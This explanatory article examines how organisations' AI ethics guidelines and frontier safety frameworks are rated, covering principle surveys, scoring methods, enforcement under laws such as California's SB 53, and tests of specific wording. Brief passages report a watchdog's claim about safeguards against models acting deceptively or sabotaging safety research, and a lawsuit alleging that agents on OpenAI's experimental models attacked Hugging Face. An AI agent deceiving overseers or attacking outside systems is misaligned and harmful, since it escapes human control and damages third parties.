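# Assessing the quality of organisations' AI guidelines and principles, and whether the assessments agree

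## What AI guidelines are and how they are rated

An AI guideline is a published document in which an organisation states how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them. Some are a single page of principles, which are general aims such as fairness or transparency. Longer ones add mechanisms, which are the procedures, roles, tests or sanctions that put a principle into effect. Researchers and advocacy groups rate these documents so that regulators, investors and the public can tell which ones commit an organisation to anything. A rating is useful for that purpose only if another rater would reach a similar result and a good score is related to how the organisation behaves.

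### Kinds of guideline

A statement of principles lists an organisation's aims and sometimes the things it will refuse to do. Google published one in 2018. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), it included a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance, which Google replaced in February 2025 with language about "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Because such statements can change, a rating applies only to the version that was assessed.

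Professional bodies write codes for their members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, drew up its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* through an international task force (ACM, 2018). The code covers all computing work, and only a small part of it concerns AI. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that the ACM asks members to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems.

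Governments also write guidance for their own staff. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK government (2025) gives public bodies ten principles, including lawful use, security and "meaningful human control", with practical advice under each. The tenth principle refers staff to their own organisation's policies. The government also requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions.

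Those policies are a kind of guideline that sets rules for what employees may do with AI tools at work. One example is *Use of Publicly Available Generative AI*, from the executive branch of North Carolina's state government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in American states, lists it as a "use policy", separately from the same branch's *Principles for Responsible Use of AI*. An organisation can therefore have several guidelines in force at once, and a rater has to decide which to read.

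A safety framework is a published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from a developer's frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are examples. The developer states in the framework which dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if a model turns out to have them.

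### How they multiplied

Most of the ethics documents appeared within a few years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020. Research and professional organisations were among the earliest to publish, and private companies published the most. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, counts more than 160 guidelines, few of them with any means of enforcement. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) reviewed 200 documents for *Worldwide AI Ethics* and found that 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. They suggest that a run of scandals may explain the peak. In 2016 journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car caused a death for the first time, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke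 over the use of personal data in political advertising.

Each team counted only the guidelines it could find and read, so even together these totals are not a complete count. The collections also overlap, because Corrêa and colleagues used AlgorithmWatch's inventory as one of their starting points.

Safety frameworks came later, through a series of international summits. Six companies published outlines of their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish full frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the document archive AGORA, requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. If a company cannot stay below them, it must not develop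 or deploy the model. The promise was voluntary, and other companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, includes twelve companies that have published a framework and six signatories that have not. The European Union and California have since written such frameworks into their rules for the largest developers.

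### The 84-document survey

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, made the best-known attempt to find out whether organisations' principles agree on what ethical AI requires. They searched four online collections of guidelines, followed Google results down to the 200th listing, checked the references of every document they found, and looked for new ones until 23 April 2019. They kept texts that took a moral position on AI and were written in one of five European languages, which left 84 documents. Companies had issued 19 of these and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and none came from a country in Africa or South America.

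One researcher then read all 84 documents and labelled every relevant passage, producing 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into eleven groups.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the words counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, accessibility, redress |
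| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

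No principle appears in every document, but the top five each appear in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence on those five. The counts depend partly on how terms are grouped. "Justice and fairness" covers about twenty words, so a document that mentions only accessibility counts towards the 68, whereas "dignity" covers just one. Corrêa and colleagues grouped the contents of their 200 documents under seventeen principles, merging doing good with avoiding harm, and safety with trustworthiness. Their leading principles were still much the same, with reliability and safety added, which is some evidence that the convergence does not just reflect one team's categories.

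The guidelines share a vocabulary, but Jobin and colleagues found that they differ in how they interpret each principle, why they consider it important, to whom they apply it and how they would put it into practice. Organisations that favour transparency variously want developers to disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of their systems or their investments in AI. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose audits, while companies tend to propose technical fixes. Organisations that call for responsibility place it on developers, designers, "institutions" or industry, and they disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Some demands are also hard to reconcile, such as using larger and more varied datasets, which may reduce bias, and giving individuals more control over their data.

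Corrêa and colleagues also found that documents in the larger collection interpret similar principles differently. The Internet Society connects fairness with economic opportunity for all, while a set of principles from New Zealand defines it as AI systems not doing unjust harm. IBM asks designers to respect the values of "your user group", which may be small and select, while another document refers to "the people".

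Guidelines cannot be rated well by the simplest method, which is to count the principles each document names. Most documents would get similar marks, and two organisations could both earn a point for transparency after promising quite different things.

### How a rating works

Jobin and colleagues described the documents they studied but did not grade them. Similarly, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the components that published safety frameworks share, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights (the files that hold a trained model), without scoring the frameworks. Even when documents are scored, the scores may not measure quality. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Governance Mapping project, which scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from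 1 to 3 on how extensively each one covers each of 24 kinds of risk. A document with several clear and specific sentences about a risk is rated as having good coverage even if the measures in it are foolish.

To judge quality, a rater needs a standard and a way of turning it into scores. That method is an assessment framework, and it has five parts:

- the unit assessed, which may be one document, everything an organisation has published, or the organisation itself;
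- the criteria, which are the features that the rater looks for;
- the scale for scoring each criterion;
- the weights, which fix how much each criterion counts;
- the rule for combining the scores into a total.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at the organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, each with a seven-step scale from 0 to 100%. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, and a weighted average gives the total. The researchers left out research papers and model cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), although SaferAI's previous rating had covered all public documents.

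To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a rater uses three criteria to compare two invented documents, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names someone who deals with breaches | 50% | 100 | 25 |
| Sets measurable limits | 30% | 50 | 50 |
| Affected people helped to write it | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted total | | 65 | 47.5 |

The total for A is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 65. The total for B is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 47.5, so A ranks higher. A second rater who cares more about participation might swap the first and last weights. A's total then falls to 35 and B's rises to 70, although the documents and their scores are the same. A third rater might think that a guideline is only as good as its weakest part and take the lowest score as the total, which gives A 0 and B 25.

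### Three senses of agreement

To say that assessments of guidelines "agree" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Inter-rater agreement is how closely the scores of different people, or programs, match when they apply the same criteria to the same document. Suppose a colleague reads B's clause on breaches more generously and gives it 50 where the original rater gave 25. B's total rises from 47.5 to 60, which removes most of A's lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with their own scale, because the boundary between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp.

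Two assessment frameworks agree when they rank the same organisations in a similar order. The usual measure of this is rank correlation, which runs from -1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The two sets of weights above rank A and B in opposite orders, a rank correlation of -1, even though both raters accepted every individual score. Neither rater has necessarily made a mistake, since they may be measuring different things.

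A score may or may not match the organisation's conduct. Document A earned half its possible points for naming someone who deals with breaches, but that person may never have opened a case. Whether this counts against the rating depends on what the rater set out to measure, which is the question of validity. The score of 65 may be a sound rating of the text, but using it to predict whether the organisation will keep its word requires separate evidence, which agreement among people reading the same text cannot provide.

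### Five views of quality

The three criteria in the example were arbitrary, but real raters have to defend theirs, and they do so from five main views of what makes a guideline good. The first is that a guideline is worth little unless someone can detect a breach and attach a consequence to it. The second is that quality depends mainly on wording, and that a good text specifies who must do what, when, and by what measure. The third is that people who use AI or feel its effects should have helped write or revise the document. Stelling and colleagues take a fourth view, judging a developer's document by how closely it matches the risk management already practised in aviation and nuclear power. The fifth is that a document alone is not enough to judge, so a panel of experts should assess the whole company, with its published policies as one part of the evidence.

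## The view that a guideline needs enforcement

Critics often complain that nothing happens to an organisation that ignores its own AI guidelines. They think a rater should look for enforcement first, and argue that without it, guidelines won't change what staff do. Some add that unenforced guidelines do harm by persuading legislators that the industry already governs itself.

### Hagendorff's 22 guidelines

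In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) asked whether guidelines affect the decisions of people who build AI, and answered "No, most often not." The paper compares 22 prominent guidelines. Hagendorff searched six databases for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles", followed the first 25 results, and found three more documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. The sample excludes texts over five years old or not in English, and most that were purely national or from a single company. It includes the short lists from Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI because media coverage had made them well known. The documents range from 75 words (Microsoft) to more than 108,000 (the engineers' association IEEE).

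Hagendorff then recorded which of 22 issues each guideline covered, normally counting an issue only if the guideline gave it at least a paragraph. Privacy and fairness each appear in 18 guidelines and accountability in 17. Engineers have, or could develop, technical fixes for these issues. Only two guidelines discuss the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and low-paid data labelling. Hardly any discuss political abuse such as automated propaganda, and none mentions industry funding of university research.

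Only four of the guidelines cover certification of AI products, and only three cover protection for whistleblowers. Both measures can help with enforcement, because a certifier can withdraw a certificate and a whistleblower may be the only person willing to reveal that a company has broken its commitments. Most of these guidelines call for accountability but omit two of the obvious ways to achieve it.

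Hagendorff's explanation is that ethics has no means of its own to reinforce its demands. A company that departs from its principles may lose some of its reputation, and an engineer may be expelled from a professional body, but neither threat is strong. Commercial pressure works against the principles every day, since firms value speed, seldom train engineers in ethics and give them few ways to raise concerns. There are exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from the military project Maven after its employees protested, although Hagendorff notes that fear for the company's reputation could also explain that decision.

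The main empirical support for this view is a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make ethical decisions on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Only some participants saw the ACM's code of ethics first, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of the decisions. This is good evidence that merely showing people a code has little effect, but the experiment did not test what happens when an employer trains staff in a code and disciplines those who break it.

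Research on other professions helps to fill that gap. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) on codes and unethical behaviour at work. Merely having a code had no discernible effect, but codes did have an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. This finding supports the enforcement view more directly than the experiment does, though it does not come from AI companies.

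### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

AI principles have come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which makes them look credible because doctors have worked with such principles for decades. Mittelstadt argues, however, that medical principles influence doctors because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks those institutions in four respects.

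The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. They work for companies whose main duties are to shareholders, and the people an AI system affects may want something quite different from what the company selling it wants.

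Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code dates from 1847. Doctors have revised their standards after terrible failures, including the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code, and have built up a detailed account of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account. They also rarely see the people their decisions harm, and it is often impossible to trace a fault to one person.

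The third difference is in the methods for putting principles into practice. A principle such as fairness has to become a rule, and then a requirement for a particular system. People can reasonably disagree about the choice made at each step, so wide agreement on the principle does not mean agreement on the requirement. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and tested policies for making choices like these. Researchers have proposed methods for AI, but mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

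Finally, medicine has sanctions. Patients can sue for malpractice, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence. The ACM and IEEE can expel a member, but in most countries nobody needs a licence to write software, so an expelled member can keep working. Mittelstadt concludes that a company gains reputation by signing up to vague principles without giving anything up. He recommends binding accountability structures, independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

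An analogy like this can show what is missing, but it does not prove that nothing else could take its place. It also applies better to some guidelines than to others. The first three differences are serious obstacles for a worldwide code meant to guide every AI developer. They matter less for one company's safety framework, which has a single author and a narrow aim and which managers can turn into instructions for their staff. The lack of sanctions is a problem for both.

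### Do guidelines delay law?

Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that specific laws are unnecessary. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the same charge. Haggstrom (2019) quotes him as saying that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives among the group's 52 experts had the non-negotiable principles deleted from its guidelines.

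These accounts support the claim that companies tried to weaken a guideline. It is harder to establish whether guidelines delayed legislation, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. Corrêa and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of AI-related bills passed into law each year rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, a period that includes the years when guidelines were multiplying fastest. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Guidelines did not prevent legislation, though it might have come sooner or been stricter without them.

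### How many guidelines can anyone enforce?

In AlgorithmWatch's inventory, the best-known attempt at such a count, Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 documents, or about 6%. Companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while state bodies mainly made recommendations to public administrations. The difference matters to a rater because a company that makes a voluntary commitment accepts an obligation, though without saying what follows if it fails, while a body that issues a recommendation only asks somebody else to act.

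How many guidelines count as enforceable depends on what qualifies as enforcement. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) calls a guideline a "binding agreement" if the organisation that issued it can sanction non-compliance. This is a fairly low standard. A company meets it if people can report violations to an ethics board or an ombudsperson (someone who handles complaints) with the power to question the company's decisions, even without the power to reverse them. The inventory leaves out laws, since they are binding by definition.

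Corrêa and colleagues applied a different test to their 200 documents, asking whether each proposed legally binding rules, such as mandatory requirements and prohibitions. Only nine (4.5%) did, while 196 (98%) proposed non-binding guidance, so at least five proposed both. Governments issued 48 of the documents (24%), and 18.7% of those proposed binding rules. That is nine documents, so all the binding proposals came from governments.

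The two results, 6% and 4.5%, could refer to almost entirely different documents, even though they look like measurements of the same thing. For example, AlgorithmWatch lists a 2018 document from ADEL, a private-sector body in France, as a binding agreement. That document cannot be among the nine that Corrêa and colleagues counted, because all nine came from governments. Mittelstadt's argument implies a third test, whether someone can lose their livelihood over a breach. The table applies all three tests to some invented documents.

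| Document | Can the issuer sanction a breach? | Does it propose binding law? | Can a breach cost someone their livelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy with an ombudsperson who can only question decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Professional code with expulsion as the only penalty | Yes | No | No, if members need no licence |
| Ministry paper proposing a ban that parliament has not passed | No | Yes | No |
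| Licensing board's code, with loss of licence for a breach | Yes | Only if it calls for new legal rules | Yes |

All three tests support the conclusion that enforceable guidelines were rare around 2020. But they would differ greatly on which guidelines were enforceable, and a rating has to classify each guideline correctly.

### What an unenforced guideline can still do

Defenders of guidelines reply that a document can have an effect without legal or professional sanctions. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) responds to Luke Munn's claim that ethical guidelines are useless. Lundgren considers most of Munn's criticism unfair and misguided, and points out that various guidelines already contain what Munn proposed instead.

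Guidelines may influence what people in the field pay attention to. AlgorithmWatch criticises most guidelines but thinks that they shape research projects and expectations. Its example is algorithmic bias, which companies and institutions now discuss almost by default when they introduce an AI system. But scandals such as the COMPAS case drew attention to bias in the same years and could have prompted both the guidelines and the discussion. Discussing bias also does not necessarily reduce it.

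AlgorithmWatch describes published promises as "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold an organisation to them. It adds that if an organisation has no governance mechanism, outsiders may reasonably assume that its principles are window-dressing until it proves otherwise. A rater could apply the same rule by crediting a promise without such a mechanism only when the organisation supplies evidence that it has acted on it.

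The best evidence for the defenders is that voluntary documents sometimes become law. Corrêa and colleagues cite Elizabeth Seger's argument that principles are a useful starting point for regulation and help bring a society's own culture into the new rules. Safety frameworks began as voluntary and are now compulsory for the largest developers in California. Legislators probably found it easier to require them once several companies had shown what they could look like.

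A low score for enforcement therefore doesn't measure the quality of the whole document, though an unenforced guideline may still be easy to break. When a guideline contributes wording to a later law, its influence comes from its content, which a criterion about sanctions will miss. AlgorithmWatch itself warns that its categories are unsuitable for judging the quality of a document's ethical positions.

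### What the law now adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework legally enforceable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that major developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A watchdog group that spots a breach can complain, but only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

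Other parts of the law make breaches easier to detect. According to the National Law Review, developers must review their frameworks every year and update them within 30 days of a material change. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report problems, and no developer may retaliate against employees who report safety risks. The law now requires these companies to provide whistleblower protection, which Hagendorff found in three of 22 guidelines.

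The first public accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that at that level the framework required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

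In November 2026 the state did sue OpenAI, over a different matter. In July, agents running on the company's experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices.

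The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the case still matters for rating guidelines. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general, so a company's public statement about safety can expose it to legal action even if the statement mentions no sanction and no AI law applies to it. The risk is greater for a statement of fact such as "we monitor every test", which a court can find false, than for one such as "we value safety", which is very hard to disprove.

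The EU has similar rules. It published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the code come from the AI Act, and developers can use the code to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter have to write a safety framework and implement it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than a single penalty under SB 53.

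New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not take effect until January 2027, so the state cannot yet have enforced it. Illinois lawmakers took up the same approach in SB 315. At the federal level, Duball reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out. A developer may therefore face both voluntary and binding rules, sometimes on the same subject.

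### Do penalties reward vaguer promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose the attorney general has a 60% chance of proving a breach of a precise clause and a 10% chance of proving a breach of a vague one. With the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $600,000 for violating the precise clause and $100,000 for violating the vague one. A company's lawyers might therefore advise adding phrases such as "as appropriate".

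In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Unclear wording evidently gives a company room to contest an accusation. But SB 53 cannot have caused this ambiguity, because OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, months before California enacted the law. A better test would compare versions of several companies' frameworks from before and after the law took effect.

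There are also reasons to expect a limited effect. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing, so it gives the company little reason to rewrite a document that customers and investors also read. SB 53 itself sets some duties, including the deadlines for reporting incidents, and a company cannot escape these by writing a vaguer framework. But the developer still chooses most of the promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The worry is therefore plausible, but one dispute over older wording is too little evidence to settle it. Legislators could reduce the risk by writing more of the required content into the statute.

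### A ladder of enforceability

The following scale separates enforcement mechanisms by the most serious consequence a breach could bring. A rater who scored enforcement only as present or absent would treat an ombudsperson and a million-dollar fine alike.

| Rung | Consequence of a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the issuer has promised nothing | A recommendation addressed to other organisations |
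| 1 | Public criticism | A company's voluntary list of principles |
| 2 | A named person or board can question the decision | A policy with an ombudsperson |
| 3 | The issuer or a certifier can impose a sanction | Expulsion from the ACM, or loss of a certificate |
| 4 | A public authority can act under general law or an agreement | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| 5 | A law penalises breach of the document itself | A safety framework under SB 53 |

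Agreements with a regulator belong on rung 4. For example, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, the California Attorney General's Office announced that the state had obtained concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The scale works better for individual promises than for whole documents, because one guideline can contain both a factual commitment that a court could examine and an aspiration that nobody could enforce. A promise should drop a rung if only employees could know about a breach and they have no safe way to report it, or if the wording is too unclear for an official to prove a breach. The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework would start on rung 5, because SB 53 covers it. A rater who accepted the company's view that the clause was ambiguous would move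 it down to 4, and one who agreed with Calvin would leave it at 5.

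## The view that a guideline must be specific

Some raters judge a guideline mainly by its specificity, because nobody can enforce a promise until it is clear what would break it. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex because they read the same clause differently.

Vague wording also causes trouble inside an organisation. An engineer whose employer has promised "fair" systems still has to decide which groups to compare, how large a difference between them is acceptable, and whether a bad result should delay a release. A colleague on another project may decide these things differently, and both can claim to have followed the guideline. An auditor who later checks their work has no standard to judge it by, since almost any result is fair in some sense of the word.

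Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, warns against "suitcase terms", which mean different things to different people. A committee can agree on such a term while drafting and discover that its members disagree about the meaning only when someone has to apply it.

### Stix's conditions for actionable principles

Stix considers principles actionable if governments can turn them into policy, and few had met that standard by 2021. An exception was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. The Commission based the legal obligations it first proposed for high-risk AI systems on the seven requirements in these guidelines.

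Stix studied how the group worked and picked out three features. The group's members included lawyers, ethicists, machine learning researchers and trade unionists. It asked for public comments on a draft about six months into the writing. It asked again after publication, when the Commission ran a trial of the group's assessment list that included day-long interviews with 50 companies. It also supplied "toolboxes" of methods for meeting the requirements, from software testing to certification.

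Stix then proposes three conditions for future principles:

- a landscape assessment before drafting, covering what the technology can do, what the law already requires and what the public understands;
- participation by a wide range of people, with chances to comment before, during and after the drafting;
- mechanisms that tell readers how to carry out each recommendation and who should do it.

The landscape assessment can make a broad principle more concrete. Stix's example is the principle that AI "should not unduly influence human agency". An assessment might show that no technical tool can catch all synthetic audio and video, and that the public knows little about them. It might also show that a California law makes online bots identify themselves but does not cover everything an AI system produces. The drafters could then write a requirement to fill that gap.

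The evidence for these conditions is thin. Stix examined one group that succeeded and did not look for groups that worked the same way and failed. The Commission also set up the group, so it may have been ready to use the results whatever procedure the group followed. The landscape assessment has no clear counterpart in the group's work. Stix supports it with the case of a New York City task force, whose critics traced its weak recommendations partly to a lack of resources for studying the city's systems. A rater would also struggle to check the first two conditions from a document alone, because they concern how people produced it.

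### From 91 guidelines to a list of requirements

Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, tried to extract specific requirements from guidelines that already existed. They took 82 documents from the survey by Jobin and colleagues, added nine more, and collected the advice relevant to people who develop AI or use it in an organisation. They wrote this advice out as instructions under the survey's eleven principles. "Justice and fairness" alone has sixteen subheadings, with instructions such as these:

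- Developers should look for unfair bias at every stage of development and eliminate what they find.
- Organisations should carry out a "discrimination impact assessment" before they use a system.
- People should be able to get a free and easily accessible explanation of a decision about them.
- An organisation with any sign of unfair bias in its system should demonstrate to a competent authority that it has eliminated the bias.

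These instructions are much more useful to an engineer than the word "fairness" because each describes something to do. But most of them still lack a measure, a limit or a date. One is to "consider" using algorithms designed for fairness, which a company could do without ever using them. Another is to provide redress "in a timely manner", with no number of days given. The list was pooled from 91 documents, so it could not include thresholds that those documents had not set.

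Ryan and Stahl acknowledge that telling people what they should do does not help if they do not know how to do it. They also did not check whether the instructions were consistent, so a developer who adopted the whole list might find that a requirement to protect privacy conflicts with one to be transparent.

### The value choices behind the details

Choosing the missing details often requires a value judgement. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) identifies five choices that an organisation makes when it turns principles into guidance. It draws on methods that American and Australian defence bodies have published for applying their AI principles, and on a review of the wider literature on AI governance.

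| Choice | What the organisation decides | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle model | How many stages to divide a system's development and use into | Too few stages leave risks unexamined, while too many make the guidance unwieldy and soon out of date |
| Stakeholders | Whose input counts, and whether they only give advice or help reach the conclusions | A wider group serves the public interest better but is harder to involve meaningfully, especially in secret projects |
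| Aim of accountability | Whether to aim at compliance, reporting, oversight or enforcement | Audits before use favour compliance, while reports afterwards favour openness and public trust |
| Audit rules | Who audits, when, and with what measures | Insiders have more information and outsiders are more impartial |
| Transparency and traceability | How much to disclose about the system and how people built it | Disclosure helps outsiders find ethical risks but can conflict with military secrecy |

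A long and detailed document can still leave these choices open. The US Defense Innovation Unit gives staff worksheets with questions such as "have you clearly defined tasks?" Blanchard and colleagues object that the unit gives no criteria for answering them. The decisions then fall to individual developers and operators, who may have no expertise in ethics.

If an organisation's guideline is vague, people lower down therefore still have to make the value choices, which they do case by case and seldom publish. This is a strong argument for specificity, since outsiders can criticise a choice only if they know about it. However, detailed guidance for one use may not suit another. An AI system for ordering uniforms, for instance, does not carry the risks of one in a weapon. Blanchard and colleagues note that higher-level guidance helps less with any single case but supports consistent decisions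 across many.

### A test for specific wording

A rater can judge whether a rule is specific enough by asking whether two independent readers would agree on what it requires. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026), a study of instructions for AI agents, uses this test to decide whether a rule is fully present.

The study covers AGENTS.md files, which programmers add to software projects to tell AI coding agents how to behave. Zietsman scores each file on five features: a definition of success, criteria for judging the work, limits on the agent's scope, rules for handling different kinds of data, and a check before the agent hands over its work. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1, so the maximum total is 5. Zietsman scores the definition of success as follows.

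| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit, so that two independent readers would agree | The task is complete when every changed file has a finding with four listed details |
| 0.5 | Implied, so that a reasonable reader could infer the intention or interpret it differently | "Analyse the codebase and provide your findings." |
| 0 | Absent | "Help the user with their coding questions." |

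Zietsman collected 34 files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had three AI models score them separately. The mean total was 2.81. Of the features scored, the final check had the highest mean, 0.70, and the rules for different kinds of data had the lowest, 0.34. Two of the three models gave most files only half a point for their definition of success, which suggests that the writers had a goal in mind but did not state it precisely.

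Zietsman's main finding is that 37% of the 102 scores (three models scored each of 34 files) indicate an incomplete file. This figure depends on the cut-off, which is 3.0 in the scoring rules but 2.5 in the results. The median score was 2.5, so at least half of the scores would indicate an incomplete file if the cut-off were 3.0. The highest-scoring file, with a mean of 4.67, was Zietsman's own, although the models did not know who had written it.

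The models also differed in strictness, with mean totals of 2.24, 2.51 and 3.68. This is consistent with raters' tendency to agree less when they score specificity. The scores were only guesses about whether two readers would agree. A more direct method would be to give two people the same rule and the same cases, and count how often they reach the same answer.

These files differ from an organisation's public guideline. An agent acts on its instructions at once, while employees can ask a manager what a guideline means. The programmer wants the agent to obey and can correct the wording as soon as something goes wrong. A company that publishes a guideline is making a promise to outsiders, who may complain or sue, so it has a reason to word it loosely. Zietsman's percentages therefore cannot be applied to public guidelines, but the scale and the test can. Both measure only whether a rule is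 present and clear, so a file could score 5 and still contain the wrong rules, as Zietsman acknowledges.

### Rewriting a promise about fairness

Suppose a company sells software that recommends job applicants for interview, and its guideline includes the sentence "We will ensure our systems are fair." The table below shows this promise rewritten in three steps, with four elements of each version scored on Zietsman's scale.

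| Version | Wording | Actor | Measure | Threshold | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | We will ensure our systems are fair. | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | The head of product will ensure our hiring software is fair. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2 | The head of product will ensure our hiring software recommends similar shares of female and male applicants. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
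| Step 3 | Within 14 days of the end of each quarter, the head of product will calculate the shares of female and male applicants that our hiring software recommended. The lower share must be at least 90% of the higher. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The original gets half a point for its actor because "we" refers to the company but not to anyone in particular. In step 2, the word "similar" implies a limit without setting one.

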